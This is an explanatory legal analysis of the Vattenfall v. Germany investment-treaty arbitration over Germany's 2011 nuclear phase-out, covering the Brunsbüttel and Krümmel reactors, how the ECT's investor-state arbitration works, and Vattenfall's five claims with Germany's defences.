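# Vattenfall v. Germany: the investment-treaty claim over the nuclear phase-out and what it implies for halting foreign-owned AI systems

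## What did Germany shut down, and how could a Swedish company challenge it abroad?

After the reactor accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German parliament passed a law that ended the right to operate two nuclear reactors near Hamburg, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel. Vattenfall, an electricity company wholly owned by the Swedish state, ran and partly owned both. It complained to Germany's constitutional court, but in May 2012 it also began an international arbitration, *Vattenfall v. Germany*, to demand compensation. It brought this claim before three arbitrators in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), a 1994 agreement between states that protects foreign investments in energy. The two sides settled in 2021, before the arbitrators had decided whether Germany broke the treaty. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, the entry for the case in a United Nations database, lists a claim of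 4.7 billion euros and a settlement of 1.425 billion.

The case concerns what a state owes the foreign owner of a technology when it orders a halt, which requires the technology to stop operating temporarily or permanently. Nuclear reactors are an unusually well-documented example. A government that halted a foreign-owned AI system could face a similar claim if a treaty protected the owner.

### The reactors

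Brunsbüttel and Krümmel are boiling water reactors of the same German series, on the river Elbe in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany. Brunsbüttel began commercial operation in 1977 and had a capacity of about 800 megawatts. Krümmel followed in 1984 and had a capacity of 1,402 megawatts by the end of its life. Vattenfall owned 66.7 per cent of Brunsbüttel and 50 per cent of Krümmel, and was responsible for operating both. The German utility E.ON owned the rest.

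Neither Brunsbüttel nor Krümmel was producing electricity when parliament closed them. Brunsbüttel had been offline since 2007. A transformer fire stopped Krümmel in June 2007, and another transformer short-circuited after a brief restart in June 2009 (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2026, *Status report Nuclear Energy in the Federal Republic of Germany 2024*). Krümmel ran for only a few weeks that year, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, and never ran again.

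The 2011 law therefore took away the right to restart the reactors at these two sites, which were already off. That right still had financial value. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out Put to the Test in International Investment Arbitration*, a briefing for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, 2012), quotes Vattenfall's 2011 accounts, which recorded a cost of 10.5 billion Swedish kronor, then about 1.18 billion euros. The figure combined the lost book value of the two plants with larger provisions for dismantling them and handling their fuel.

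Vattenfall also owned 20 per cent of a third plant on the Elbe, Brokdorf, a 1,480-megawatt pressurised water reactor majority-owned by E.ON. Brokdorf was in good working order and kept running until the end of 2021. The UN database mentions only Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, but the arbitrators' closing document, ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), names all three plants as investments that Vattenfall said the law had harmed.

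### How German law rationed the reactors' output

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power almost a decade before Fukushima, and it had done so by limiting how much more electricity the plants could generate instead of how many more years they could run.

In June 2001 the federal government and the utilities signed an agreement to end the use of nuclear energy, and in April 2002 parliament wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement set a residual electricity quantity for each plant, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020), describes as the maximum volume of electricity that the plant could produce from 1 January 2000 onwards. A plant lost its right to operate once it had used up this quantity. The negotiators chose the amounts so that a reactor would run for about 32 years in total.

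Krümmel, for instance, received an allowance of 158.22 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Running nonstop at its full power of 1,402 megawatts, the reactor would take about thirteen years to generate that much, and longer in practice. The 2002 law set no closing date. A reactor idle for repairs used up none of its allowance, and its owner could expect to generate the same electricity later.

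Owners could also move quantities between plants. The basic rule, "old to new", let an owner close an older reactor early and run a newer one longer on what was left. The utility RWE received 107.25 terawatt-hours solely for transfer from its reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, which was already out of service, in return for dropping a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and an application for a licence. Because of such transfers, nobody could forecast when a given plant would close (IAEA, 2018). The constitutional court observed in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016) that owners could transfer the quantities only to other German reactors, and that the quantities were worthless without a reactor to use them in.

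In 2010 a new governing majority of conservative and liberal parties sought to keep the reactors running longer, as a bridge to renewable energy. Their bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2010), kept the old system and added a second column of electricity allowances to the table in the annex. Reactors that had started commercial operation by 1980 got enough for eight more years and younger ones enough for fourteen, an average of twelve. The additional allowances totalled about 1,804 terawatt-hours, compared with 2,623 in the original allotment. Parliament passed the bill as the 11th Amendment, dated 8 December 2010.

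| Reactor | Vattenfall's share | Quantity from 1 January 2000 (TWh) | Extra quantity of December 2010 (TWh) | Closing date set in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunsbüttel | 66.7% | 47.67 | 41.04 | 6 August 2011 |
| Krümmel | 50% | 158.22 | 124.16 | 6 August 2011 |
| Brokdorf | 20% | 217.88 | 146.35 | 31 December 2021 |

According to a paper of the regional parliament, Landtag Schleswig-Holstein (2010), the old and new electricity quantities together would let Brunsbüttel run for at least another 10 years, and Krümmel and Brokdorf for 23 each. The extension accounted for 8 of those years at Brunsbüttel and 14 at Krümmel. The rest, roughly two years at Brunsbüttel and nine at Krümmel, must have come from the 2002 allotment, which the reactors had not yet used up, in part because they had been idle.

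On 11 March 2011, three months after the extension became law, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactor cores melted. Within days the German government ordered several older reactors off the grid. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by a broad cross-party majority for the 13th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. The law is dated 31 July and took effect on 6 August.

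The 13th Amendment cancelled the extra quantities of 2010, which had lasted less than eight months. It left the quantities of 2002 in place. And for the first time it set a fixed closing date for every reactor, so that the right to operate now ended when the quantity ran out or when the date arrived, whichever came first. For eight reactors, including Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, the date was the day the law took effect. The other nine were to follow in stages until the end of 2022. (In the energy crisis of 2022 parliament let the last three run a few months longer, and they closed on 15 April 2023, according to BASE's *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a page of the federal nuclear waste office.)

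Under the old rules, an idle reactor's unused electricity allowance could be used later. The fixed dates hurt Vattenfall because that allowance now had value only if another reactor could use it before its own deadline, and Vattenfall's only share in a newer German reactor was a minority stake in Brokdorf. The constitutional court later faulted this part of the law but upheld most of the rest, and its rulings shaped the eventual payment.

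### How a company can sue a state under a treaty

A foreign company that objects to a new law would ordinarily go to the courts of the country that passed it. If that failed, it could ask its own government to take up the matter diplomatically, but the government may decline. Investment treaties add another route. In these agreements, states typically promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriated investments and to treat those investors fairly and without discrimination. Vattenfall accused Germany of breaking these and several related promises.

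Most such treaties have only two parties. Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959, and by 2012 Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann counted more than 2,800 worldwide. Germany had signed 139, more than any other state. For decades it had relied on them mainly to protect German companies abroad, and Vattenfall's claims were an uncomfortable reminder that Germany had made the same promises to foreign investors. The ECT, unlike most investment treaties, has many members and covers only the energy sector. It entered into force in 1998, and its signatories included most of Europe, Japan and the European Union.

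The promises would mean less to investors if only states could enforce them. The ECT, like most modern investment treaties, therefore provides for investor-state arbitration, a procedure in which a foreign investor sues a state before arbitrators instead of the state's own courts. The relevant clause is Article 26, and it works in steps:

- There must be a dispute between a member state and an investor from another member state, about an investment in the first state's territory and an alleged breach of the treaty's investment promises.
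- The two sides first try to settle. If they have not done so three months after one of them asked for a settlement, the investor may choose between the state's courts, any procedure the two sides had agreed on earlier, and international arbitration.
- If the investor chooses arbitration, it picks the institution or rules from a short list, which includes ICSID, the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes.
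- The arbitrators decide according to the treaty and international law. Their decision, called an award, binds both sides.

Arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it, as when two companies put an arbitration clause in their contract. Vattenfall and Germany had no such contract, and no German official had to approve the claim in 2012. Instead, under Article 26 of the treaty, each member state gives its "unconditional consent" in advance to arbitration with any qualifying investor. The investor completes the agreement by accepting in writing, usually in the request for arbitration itself. Germany had therefore agreed to be sued when it joined the treaty in the 1990s, years before Vattenfall owned any of these reactors.

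Under Article 26 an investor need not try the national courts first, and Vattenfall pursued both routes in parallel. Its German competitors E.ON and RWE filed constitutional complaints against the same law, but they could not bring treaty claims because a German company is not a foreign investor in Germany. Vattenfall was the country's only foreign nuclear operator, as the law blog Dispute Resolution Germany (2012) noted when the case began. At Krümmel, Vattenfall and a German company each owned half of the reactor and lost it on the same day under the same law, but they had different remedies because Vattenfall was Swedish.

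### Who decides, and what they can order

ICSID supplies procedural rules, a secretariat and hearing rooms, but a new tribunal, normally of three people, decides each case. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides try to agree on a president. If they cannot, the president of the World Bank, who automatically chairs ICSID's governing council, appoints one.

Forming the tribunal took seven months from the request. Vattenfall named Daniel Price, an American, and Germany named Vaughan Lowe, a British professor. Two ICSID ballots failed to produce a president acceptable to both sides. ICSID was about to appoint one itself when the parties agreed on Albert Jan van den Berg of the Netherlands, and the tribunal was complete on 14 December 2012. Germany then pressed Price about his disclosures, the statements in which arbitrators report ties that might cast doubt on their independence.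 Price resigned on 11 January 2013, saying he wished to avoid delay. Vattenfall replaced him with another American, Charles Brower, and the case resumed on 25 February.

A tribunal of this kind stands outside the German legal system. It can find that a law breaks Germany's promises under the treaty, but it cannot strike the law down, as a constitutional court might. It normally awards money, partly because investors ask for it and partly because monetary awards are easier to enforce. Article 54 of the ICSID Convention, the 1965 treaty that created the centre, requires every member state to enforce an award's financial obligations as it would a final judgment of its own courts, but does not require this for other kinds of order. The losing side cannot appeal on the substance. It can only ask a new committee to annul the award on a few narrow grounds, such as a serious departure from procedure.

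Tribunals can in principle order remedies other than payment. The ECT allows for this possibility, since it lets a state pay damages instead of any other remedy where a regional or local authority caused the breach. But Vattenfall was not trying to restart its reactors through the arbitration. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company wanted compensation for its loss and did not question the decision to phase out nuclear power. In their closing order, the arbitrators wrote that the case was about whether owners should be compensated when a democratic decision closes a plant before the end of its economic life, and never about whether Germany should have nuclear plants.

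That description is accurate about the remedy, since Brunsbüttel and Krümmel would have stayed shut even if Vattenfall had won everything it asked for. But such claims could still affect policy, because a government that expects a bill of several billion euros may decide differently in the first place.

### Why a state-owned company could claim

Vattenfall could use a procedure meant for investors even though the Swedish state owns it. The ECT's definition of an investor includes any company organised under the law of a member state, regardless of who holds the shares. The parent company, Vattenfall AB, is a Swedish public limited company, so it qualifies on the wording of the treaty.

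The ICSID Convention is a little more demanding, because it covers disputes between a state and a national of another state, but not disputes between two states. Vattenfall could not bring a claim under it if the company were treated as the Swedish state. Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who led the drafting of the convention, later proposed a test that tribunals have used since. Under this test, a state-owned company can bring a claim unless it acts as its government's agent or performs an essentially governmental function. In 1999 the tribunal in *CSOB v. Slovakia* applied the test to a bank whose main owner was the Czech state, and let the claim proceed because the bank's activities were commercial. Vattenfall's business of generating electricity in Germany and selling it at a profit looks commercial too.

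Germany contested the tribunal's jurisdiction over the claimants on several grounds and asked it to rule on these objections separately from the merits. The tribunal refused in September 2014. The case ended before a decision on liability, so it set no precedent on how far a state-owned company can rely on the ECT.

The same issue was harder for the Bundesverfassungsgericht, which had to decide it under German constitutional law rather than the treaty. German constitutional rights protect people against the state, so companies that the German state controls generally cannot invoke them. The court had to decide whether this also excluded a company owned by a foreign state. In Vattenfall's favour, Sweden holds no public power in Germany and has no duty to protect constitutional rights there, so the company was not claiming rights that it was also bound to uphold. Against it, the company had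 no private owners whose freedom the right to property could serve. The court settled the question by looking to European Union law, which lets companies from one member state set themselves up in another and expressly includes public bodies that operate for profit. It admitted the complaint as an exception, since Vattenfall would otherwise have had no effective remedy in Germany against the law, while its private competitors had one.

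Vattenfall AB did not own the Krümmel plant or hold its licence. A German partnership did, and a chain of German companies linked that partnership to the parent in Stockholm. The parent could still claim for the plants because the ECT protects assets that a foreign investor owns or controls "directly or indirectly". Article 26 also treats a local company as foreign if investors from another member state controlled it before the dispute arose. This allowed four German companies to join Vattenfall AB in suing Germany, namely two holding companies and the partnerships that ran Brunsbüttel and Krümmel.

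For Krümmel, the claim depended on the word "control", because Vattenfall owned only half of the plant. Its subsidiary was the managing partner, which supports the claim of control, but E.ON owned the other half. A claim by the partnership in its own name therefore concerned a plant in which a German company, with no rights under the treaty, had an equal stake.

### The course of the case

- **14 May 2012:** ICSID receives the request for arbitration. It registers the case on 31 May.
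- **14 December 2012:** The tribunal is complete. After the change of arbitrator it resumes work on 25 February 2013.
- **2 July 2013:** The tribunal rejects Germany's attempt to have two claims about a tax on nuclear fuel dismissed at the outset.
- **27 September 2013:** Vattenfall files its full case. Germany replies on 22 August 2014.
- **10–21 October 2016:** The tribunal hears the parties in Washington. They agree to livestream the hearing, apart from confidential portions.
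- **6 December 2016:** The German constitutional court upholds most of the 13th Amendment but requires parliament to make good certain losses.
- **31 August 2018:** The tribunal rejects Germany's objection that EU law bars the claim.
- **29 September 2020:** The constitutional court rules again, this time on parliament's attempt to carry out the first judgment.
- **5 March 2021:** The German environment ministry announces a settlement under which, as Shiralkar (2021), in *Vattenfall Dispute Settled*, reports, Germany will pay 2.428 billion euros in all. The money is for four utilities, including Vattenfall.
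- **9 November 2021:** The tribunal issues its order of discontinuance, and the arbitration ends.

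## Which treaty promises did Vattenfall say Germany had broken?

Vattenfall accused Germany of breaking the ECT in five ways. The tribunal never decided whether any of these accusations was right, because the settlement ended the case first. The closing order from ICSID lists them in a single paragraph. In Vattenfall's view, Germany had:

- unlawfully expropriated its investments, contrary to Article 13 of the treaty;
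- breached obligations it had entered into with the claimants;
- denied them fair and equitable treatment;
- acted in an unreasonable and discriminatory manner;
- failed to give their investments "the most constant protection and security".

The last four promises all come from one paragraph of the treaty, Article 10(1). The German government considered the whole claim "inadmissible and unfounded", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Showdown in Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2016).

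Much less is public about how the two sides argued these points. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Brauch (2014), in *The State of Play in Vattenfall v. Germany II*, found that two years into the case neither ICSID nor the parties had published a single pleading or order, and that members of the German parliament could read only a one-page summary. More became public in October 2016, when the hearing was livestreamed. Fietta's *Public hearing held in Vattenfall v. Germany*, a law firm's note, summarises what each side argued there. Seidler's text on a video work by the artist Gabriela Löffel explains that it also used excerpts from the opening and closing arguments. Löffel's casting script, hosted by DDA Genève, reproduces several exchanges at length, though it is an edited artwork, not an official transcript. The rest of the account here is reconstructed from the treaty, from decisions in other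 cases, and from the 2012 briefing in which Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann predicted the likely claims before Vattenfall had filed its full case.

### Expropriation

Article 13 lets a state expropriate a foreign investment only if it acts in the public interest, without discrimination and under due process of law, and pays prompt, adequate and effective compensation. The same conditions apply to measures "having effect equivalent to nationalisation or expropriation".

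The 13th Amendment provided no compensation, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021) notes. If closing the reactors counted as expropriation, the lack of compensation was enough to make it unlawful, however good Germany's reasons. The arbitrators could therefore write, in paragraph 9 of their closing order, that the case was about "whether owners of nuclear power plants should receive compensation for shutting down plants" early, and not about whether Germany should have such plants.

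Vattenfall's general counsel, Anne Gynnerstedt, made a similar argument in a statement that Vattenfall published before the hearing. She said that foreign investors should not have to pay for a change in Germany's energy policy, and pointed out that Sweden compensated the German owners of its Barsebäck nuclear plant when it decided in 1997 to close the plant. Sweden chose to make that payment, so it is weak evidence of what the ECT requires, though the comparison does make Germany look ungenerous.

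Lawyers distinguish two forms of expropriation. In a direct expropriation, the state takes the owner's title. An indirect expropriation leaves title with the owner but destroys most of the investment's value or use. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann expected Vattenfall to argue only the indirect form, since nobody had taken over the reactors. At the hearing Vattenfall argued both. According to Fietta, it attacked three things that Germany had done:

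- It had revoked all the extra electricity quantities of 2010.
- It had permanently revoked the licence to operate the plants.
- It had made the older quantities worthless by destroying the market for them.

The direct expropriation claim presumably treated the licence and the electricity quantities as property in their own right that Germany had cancelled outright. The claim's weak point is that Germany gained nothing it could own or sell. The German constitutional court found no expropriation under German law largely for this reason, but the German concept is narrower than the treaty's and did not bind the arbitrators.

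Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann describe three approaches that tribunals take to indirect expropriation. Some tribunals look mainly at how severe and lasting the effect on the investment is, and give the state's purpose little or no weight. Others weigh the public benefit against the burden on the investor. A smaller group holds that general regulation in the public interest is not expropriation, whatever its effect. The result in Vattenfall's case could have depended on which approach the three arbitrators preferred. Under a test of effects alone, Vattenfall had a good claim, because the closure was permanent and a reactor has no other use.

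One of Germany's two answers on the effects was that Vattenfall had caused its own loss. *The Case against Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a press account on the website of McDermott Will & Emery, the law firm that defended Germany, reports that the government's lead counsel, Sabine Konrad, blamed a string of human and technical errors at Krümmel. She argued that Vattenfall was now trying to pass the cost to German taxpayers and that the phase-out itself had done the company no appreciable damage.

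This argument could have reduced the claim a great deal. A reactor that has barely run for four years is worth less than one in good order, and less still if the regulator might never allow a restart. But the argument probably could not have reduced the claim to nothing. Until August 2011 the owners of Krümmel held a licence and about nine years' worth of electricity from the 2002 allotment. They lost the chance to repair the reactor and use that allowance. The value of that chance depended on the likelihood of a restart, which the tribunal would have had to estimate.

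Germany's other answer concerned what to measure the loss against. If a state closes two of a company's ten power stations, the company could be seen as losing two whole investments or a fifth of one. A similar question arose in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, decided three months before the Vattenfall hearing. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single version, and the local Philip Morris company had to withdraw seven of its thirteen products. Philip Morris argued that each product was a separate investment and that Uruguay had expropriated all seven. The tribunal instead assessed the company's business as a whole, which was still profitable, and found no expropriation.

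Konrad relied on this decision in her closing, according to the script from DDA Genève. She argued that Vattenfall's business in Germany was electricity, and that a tablet computer charges equally well from lignite or nuclear power. She said the tribunal therefore had to ask how the law affected the whole integrated company, and that Vattenfall had never explained this.

Vattenfall replied that the partnerships running Krümmel and Brunsbüttel were claimants in their own right. Each had one reactor and no wider business to set against its loss. This seems the better argument. The *Philip Morris* tribunal had said that the choice depends largely on the facts, and it had looked at a single company whose products shared one market and one set of accounts. But the reply created a new difficulty, which the arbitrators noticed on the first day. If the Krümmel partnership claimed for all of its loss,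 half of the benefit would go to E.ON, which had no treaty claim of its own. The president pressed Vattenfall's counsel to explain why a shareholder with half the shares should recover more than half the damage, and in the transcript counsel struggles to answer.

### The police powers doctrine

Germany's main defence, as Fietta summarises it, was that it had reacted in good faith to the events at Fukushima and had used its right to regulate to protect its people's health. This defence did not depend on the size of the loss. In expropriation law it is called the police powers doctrine, under which a good-faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate measure to protect the public is not an expropriation, so the state owes no compensation for it. "Police" here has its older meaning of public order, health and safety. A claims commission applied the idea in 1903 to measures taken during an epidemic,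 but investment tribunals began to rely on it regularly only after 2000.

*Methanex v. United States* (2005) helped establish it. Methanex was a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. California banned MTBE because it was contaminating the state's water, partly through leaks from underground petrol tanks. Methanex claimed that the contamination was a pretext and that California's governor wanted to reward a campaign donor that made ethanol, the competing additive. The tribunal found no evidence for this claim. California had commissioned a scientific study and held public hearings before it acted, and the tribunal saw the ban as ordinary regulation.

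The tribunal then set out a general rule that a state does not expropriate when it regulates for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, unless it has given the investor specific commitments not to regulate in that way. Methanex had received no such commitments, and it had entered a market where everybody knew that governments kept chemicals under review and often banned them.

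*Philip Morris* took the doctrine further. The tribunal had already rejected the expropriation claim because the company kept most of its business, but it gave police powers as an additional reason. Under the conditions quoted by the American Society of International Law, the state must act "bona fide for the purpose of protecting the public welfare", and its action must be non-discriminatory and proportionate. The investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay contained no such exception, so the tribunal derived it from customary international law, which Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account. Ranjan (2018) criticises the reasoning behind this step in *Police Powers, Indirect Expropriation in International Investment Law*.

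Germany would have needed the same step. The United States and Canada have written definitions of indirect expropriation into their model treaties to protect health and environmental regulation, as Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann note, but the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) has no such definition. Its preamble helps Germany a little by recognising an urgent need for environmental measures, "including the decommissioning of energy installations and waste disposal". But decommissioning usually means dismantling plants that have finished their working lives, and the phrase does not address who pays when a state ends those lives early.

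It is hard to say whether a closure prompted by an accident in another country meets the conditions, because Fukushima did not change the German reactors. Their safety was the same on 12 March 2011 as on 10 March, and northern Germany does not have tsunamis like the one that hit Fukushima. In *Methanex* and *Philip Morris*, the governments were responding to problems in their own territory, namely contaminated water in California and smoking in Uruguay.

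The tribunal's president, Albert Jan van den Berg, asked Konrad a question that he stressed was hypothetical. If the reactor safety commission had found no new safety concerns, and parliament had acted only because the public now found nuclear power too frightening, how would that fit into the treaty? In the script, Konrad first objects that the question assumes the public is wrong, which the president denies. She then argues that changes in public perception are a normal source of law, and that environmental law exists because people stopped thinking it acceptable to dump acid and nuclear material at sea. Vattenfall's counsel, Kaj Hobér, replied in closing that public perception had no place in international law, either as a defence or as an excuse. He said that elections had been coming up and the government wanted to please the voters.

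Germany had the stronger argument here, at least on whether its purpose was legitimate. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), an analysis by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes that the tribunal in that case did not require Uruguay to prove that its rules had directly caused any observed improvement in health. A reasonable, good-faith attempt to address a public health concern was enough. A state also has to judge the risk of a reactor accident in advance, and the only evidence may come from abroad. The doctrine would be of little use if a state could act only after its own meltdown. Germany's constitutional court reached a similar conclusion under German law in 2016, when it held that parliament could speed up the phase-out because of Fukushima even without new findings about danger.

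But IISD cautioned that it was unclear whether tribunals would take the same approach beyond that case. Tobacco is an unusually easy example because nobody seriously disputes the harm. The investors in *Methanex* and *Philip Morris* also still had a business after the measure, so neither decision shows that a tribunal would apply the doctrine where the state had ended an investor's operation completely.

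Germany would have found it harder to show that the law was proportionate than that it had a good purpose. The law closed eight reactors at once but let nine others run for up to eleven more years. Germany could present this as a balance between safety and the electricity supply. Vattenfall could reply that a country that let nine reactors keep running, some until 2022, had no emergency that forced it to close two idle ones without compensation. Parliament could have reached the same end by setting later closure dates or by compensating owners for the electricity allowances they could no longer use. The doctrine therefore probably covered Germany's decision to give up nuclear power sooner, but it is much less clear that it covered the way the law treated rights the state had already granted.

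### Obligations entered into with the investor

The exception in *Methanex* raises the question of whether Germany had ever committed itself to let the reactors run. Vattenfall had a separate claim on this point under the last sentence of Article 10(1), which says that each state "shall observe any obligations it has entered into with an Investor" from another member state, or with that investor's investment. Lawyers call this an umbrella clause because it brings a state's other promises under the treaty's protection. If Germany breaks a contract with a foreign energy company, for instance, the company may be able to claim a breach of the ECT as well. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann note that four states, among them Australia and Norway, reserved the right to keep such disputes out of arbitration, but Germany did not.

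To succeed, an investor must identify a legally binding obligation that the state owed to it in particular. Tribunals disagree about whether a law that applies to everyone can ever meet this requirement. Two obligations might have qualified in this case, but the published documents do not show which of them Vattenfall relied on.

One was the phase-out agreement that the government and the utilities negotiated in 2000 and signed in 2001. It had many features of a bargain. The utilities accepted an end to nuclear power, and the government promised that reactors meeting the safety rules could run undisturbed until they had produced their allotted electricity. RWE gave up a lawsuit in return for part of its allowance. If a tribunal had read the agreement as a contract, the fixed closing dates set in 2011 would have been a fairly clear breach, because they stopped reactors that had not yet used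 up their allowances.

Germany could answer that the agreement was a political understanding. A government cannot sign away the right of later parliaments to change the law, and the utilities, which had ample legal advice, knew that their actual rights came from an Act of parliament that could be amended.

The other candidate was the extension that the government agreed with the utilities in September 2010. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann expected Vattenfall to use this one, which was more recent and more abruptly withdrawn. But parliament had to turn it into law too, and it then applied to every operator in the country. Neither deal fits the *Methanex* exception well, because the exception concerns promises that persuade a company to invest. Vattenfall had already owned its German reactors for years by 2010. The agreement of 2000 and 2001 is a closer match because Vattenfall was buying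 into the Hamburg utility that ran both plants at about that time, but an agreement to end nuclear power would be an unusual reason to invest.

### Fair and equitable treatment

An investor who cannot prove a binding promise may still have a claim for fair and equitable treatment. According to Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, foreign investors invoked this protection more often and more successfully than any other. Article 10(1) requires each state to give investments "fair and equitable treatment" at all times and to create stable and transparent conditions for investors. The treaty defines neither phrase. Tribunals usually read the promise as barring arbitrary conduct and protecting some of an investor's expectations.

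Zielinski (2017), in *"Legitimate Expectations" in the Vattenfall Case*, quotes a common formula for legitimate expectations from an earlier award, *Thunderbird v. Mexico*. The state's own conduct must have created a reasonable expectation, and the investor must have acted in reliance on it and suffered damage when the state failed to honour it.

Some tribunals have applied such tests more generously to investors than others. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), the arbitrators wrote that an investor expects the state to act consistently and "totally transparently", so that it can know all the relevant rules in advance, a standard few governments could meet. Later tribunals have also considered the country's circumstances and the investor's own conduct. In *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007), for example, the tribunal took into account that Lithuania was going through a political transition, when any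 investor should have expected the law to change.

Vattenfall could point to two expectations of different strength. The more obvious one came from the 2010 extension, which parliament had passed as a law and the same government withdrew within months. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall won on a closely related argument under German constitutional law. In Zielinski's account, the constitutional court held that the companies could legitimately rely on the extension because the state had appeared to encourage investment and nobody could foresee another reversal in the same parliamentary term. Years of dispute over whether the extension was constitutional did not make that reliance unreasonable.

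But the court held that a legitimate expectation existed for only a little over three months, from 8 December 2010, when the extension became law, to 16 March 2011, when a letter from the environment ministry announced a moratorium. The governing parties' declaration of October 2009 and the draft law of September 2010 were not enough to create one.

A treaty tribunal did not have to adopt these dates, but it would have faced the same problem with reliance. Vattenfall said that it had invested about 700 million euros in Brunsbüttel and Krümmel in recent years, believing that they would run again. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann think it highly unlikely that the company spent this money between the extension and its withdrawal. If it spent the money earlier, it cannot have been relying on a law that did not yet exist. So although Germany's conduct strongly supported the claim for the 2010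 quantities, Vattenfall's case that it had relied on the extension was weak.

The electricity quantities allotted in 2002 gave Vattenfall an older and probably better expectation. They came from a negotiated agreement and had been law for nine years, and Vattenfall's repairs at both plants fit with a plan to use them. Vattenfall complained that the 2011 closing dates made the quantities unusable in practice.

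Germany replied that parliament had anticipated this. According to the script, Konrad told the tribunal that the law was designed to let operators use up their old quantities by transferring them to reactors with later dates, and that it protected everyone's financial interests. This was doubtful, because Vattenfall had too little capacity of its own to use the electricity, and any buyer would have been a competitor that also faced a deadline and knew Vattenfall's allowance would soon be worthless. The constitutional court found in 2016 that neither Vattenfall nor RWE could use up substantial parts of its 2002 quantities within its own group.

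Germany also had a more general defence. Konrad stressed that the decision to leave nuclear power dated from 2002, so no owner could have expected to run reactors indefinitely. McDermott Will & Emery's *Complaint by Vattenfall Against Germany* reports that she described the closure as "a comprehensive revision of nuclear energy policy". States may revise their policies, and an investor who wants protection from such changes normally needs something more specific than the existing law. This defence works well against a claim that the extension should have lasted, but less well against a claim based on the older quantities, because those were the terms on which Germany had decided to leave nuclear power.

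### Unreasonable or discriminatory measures

Article 10(1) also forbids a state to impair an investment "by unreasonable or discriminatory measures". The two adjectives call for separate tests.

In *AES v. Hungary* (2010), another ECT case, the tribunal tested for unreasonableness by asking whether the state had a rational policy and whether its measure was reasonable in relation to that policy. Hungary had brought back regulated electricity prices after a public row about power companies' profits. The tribunal accepted that limiting very high profits was a rational policy, and it did not think political involvement in the issue made the policy irrational.

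That decision would have helped Germany with the argument about elections. Vattenfall could say, as Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann anticipated, that the law was an emotional reaction to Fukushima, since the government had called nuclear power a necessary bridge in the autumn and abandoned it by the next summer, with no change in the plants. But fear of a nuclear accident is a rational basis for policy, and closing reactors reduces the risk of one. Vattenfall would have had a stronger argument against the details of the law. It is hard to name a safety reason for granting operators a quantity of electricity and then setting dates that prevent some of them from producing it.

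To decide whether a state has discriminated, tribunals generally ask whether it treated investors in similar circumstances differently without good reason. Germany's simplest answer is that E.ON, the German co-owner of Krümmel, lost just as large a share on the same day, which makes it unlikely that the law was aimed at foreigners.

Vattenfall's subtler argument was that the same rule cost it more than it cost E.ON, its partner in the same plant. E.ON could use its half of the leftover electricity in several newer reactors with later closing dates, while Vattenfall had only a 20 per cent share of Brokdorf. Vattenfall could also challenge Krümmel's place among the eight reactors that closed at once. Krümmel was the youngest of the eight, yet Gundremmingen B in Bavaria, another boiling water reactor from 1984, was allowed to run until the end of 2017. Gundremmingen B belonged to RWE and E.ON.

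Germany could justify the choice of Krümmel by its record of incidents and its long shutdown. It could also point out that RWE, a German company like E.ON, had the same trouble as Vattenfall in using its old quantities. The law distinguished between companies by the reactors they owned, and nationality played no evident part. If a tribunal looked for discrimination against foreigners, it would probably have rejected the claim. If it asked only whether similar companies fared differently, it might have accepted the claim, and would then have had to decide whether Germany had a good reason for not evening out the difference.

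### The most constant protection and security

The last of the five claims, probably the weakest, relied on Article 10(1)'s promise that investments will enjoy "the most constant protection and security". This kind of clause originally concerned physical harm. A state breaches it if rioters burn down a foreign-owned factory and the police could reasonably have stopped them. The state must take reasonable care, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

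Nobody attacked Vattenfall's reactors, so the company needed a wider reading of the promise. Some tribunals have held that it covers legal as well as physical security, including a dependable framework of law and administration. On that view, Vattenfall could argue that by cancelling the licence and the quantities together, Germany had withdrawn the legal protection its investment depended on. The word "most" in the treaty might support a demanding standard.

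This reading is too broad, because it would make almost any harmful change in the law a breach. The tribunal in *AES* accepted that the duty could extend beyond physical protection in some cases, but held that it does not protect investors against reasonable legislation in pursuit of a rational public policy. Any breach Vattenfall could prove under this duty would be easier to prove under fair and equitable treatment. Lawyers often include such a claim anyway, because it takes little work to add and arbitrators disagree about how far the duty extends.

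### The nuclear fuel tax

Besides challenging the phase-out, Vattenfall made two claims against a tax that Germany charged from 2011 on the fuel nuclear operators loaded into their reactors. On 10 January 2013, less than a month after the tribunal was complete, Germany tried to have both claims dismissed.

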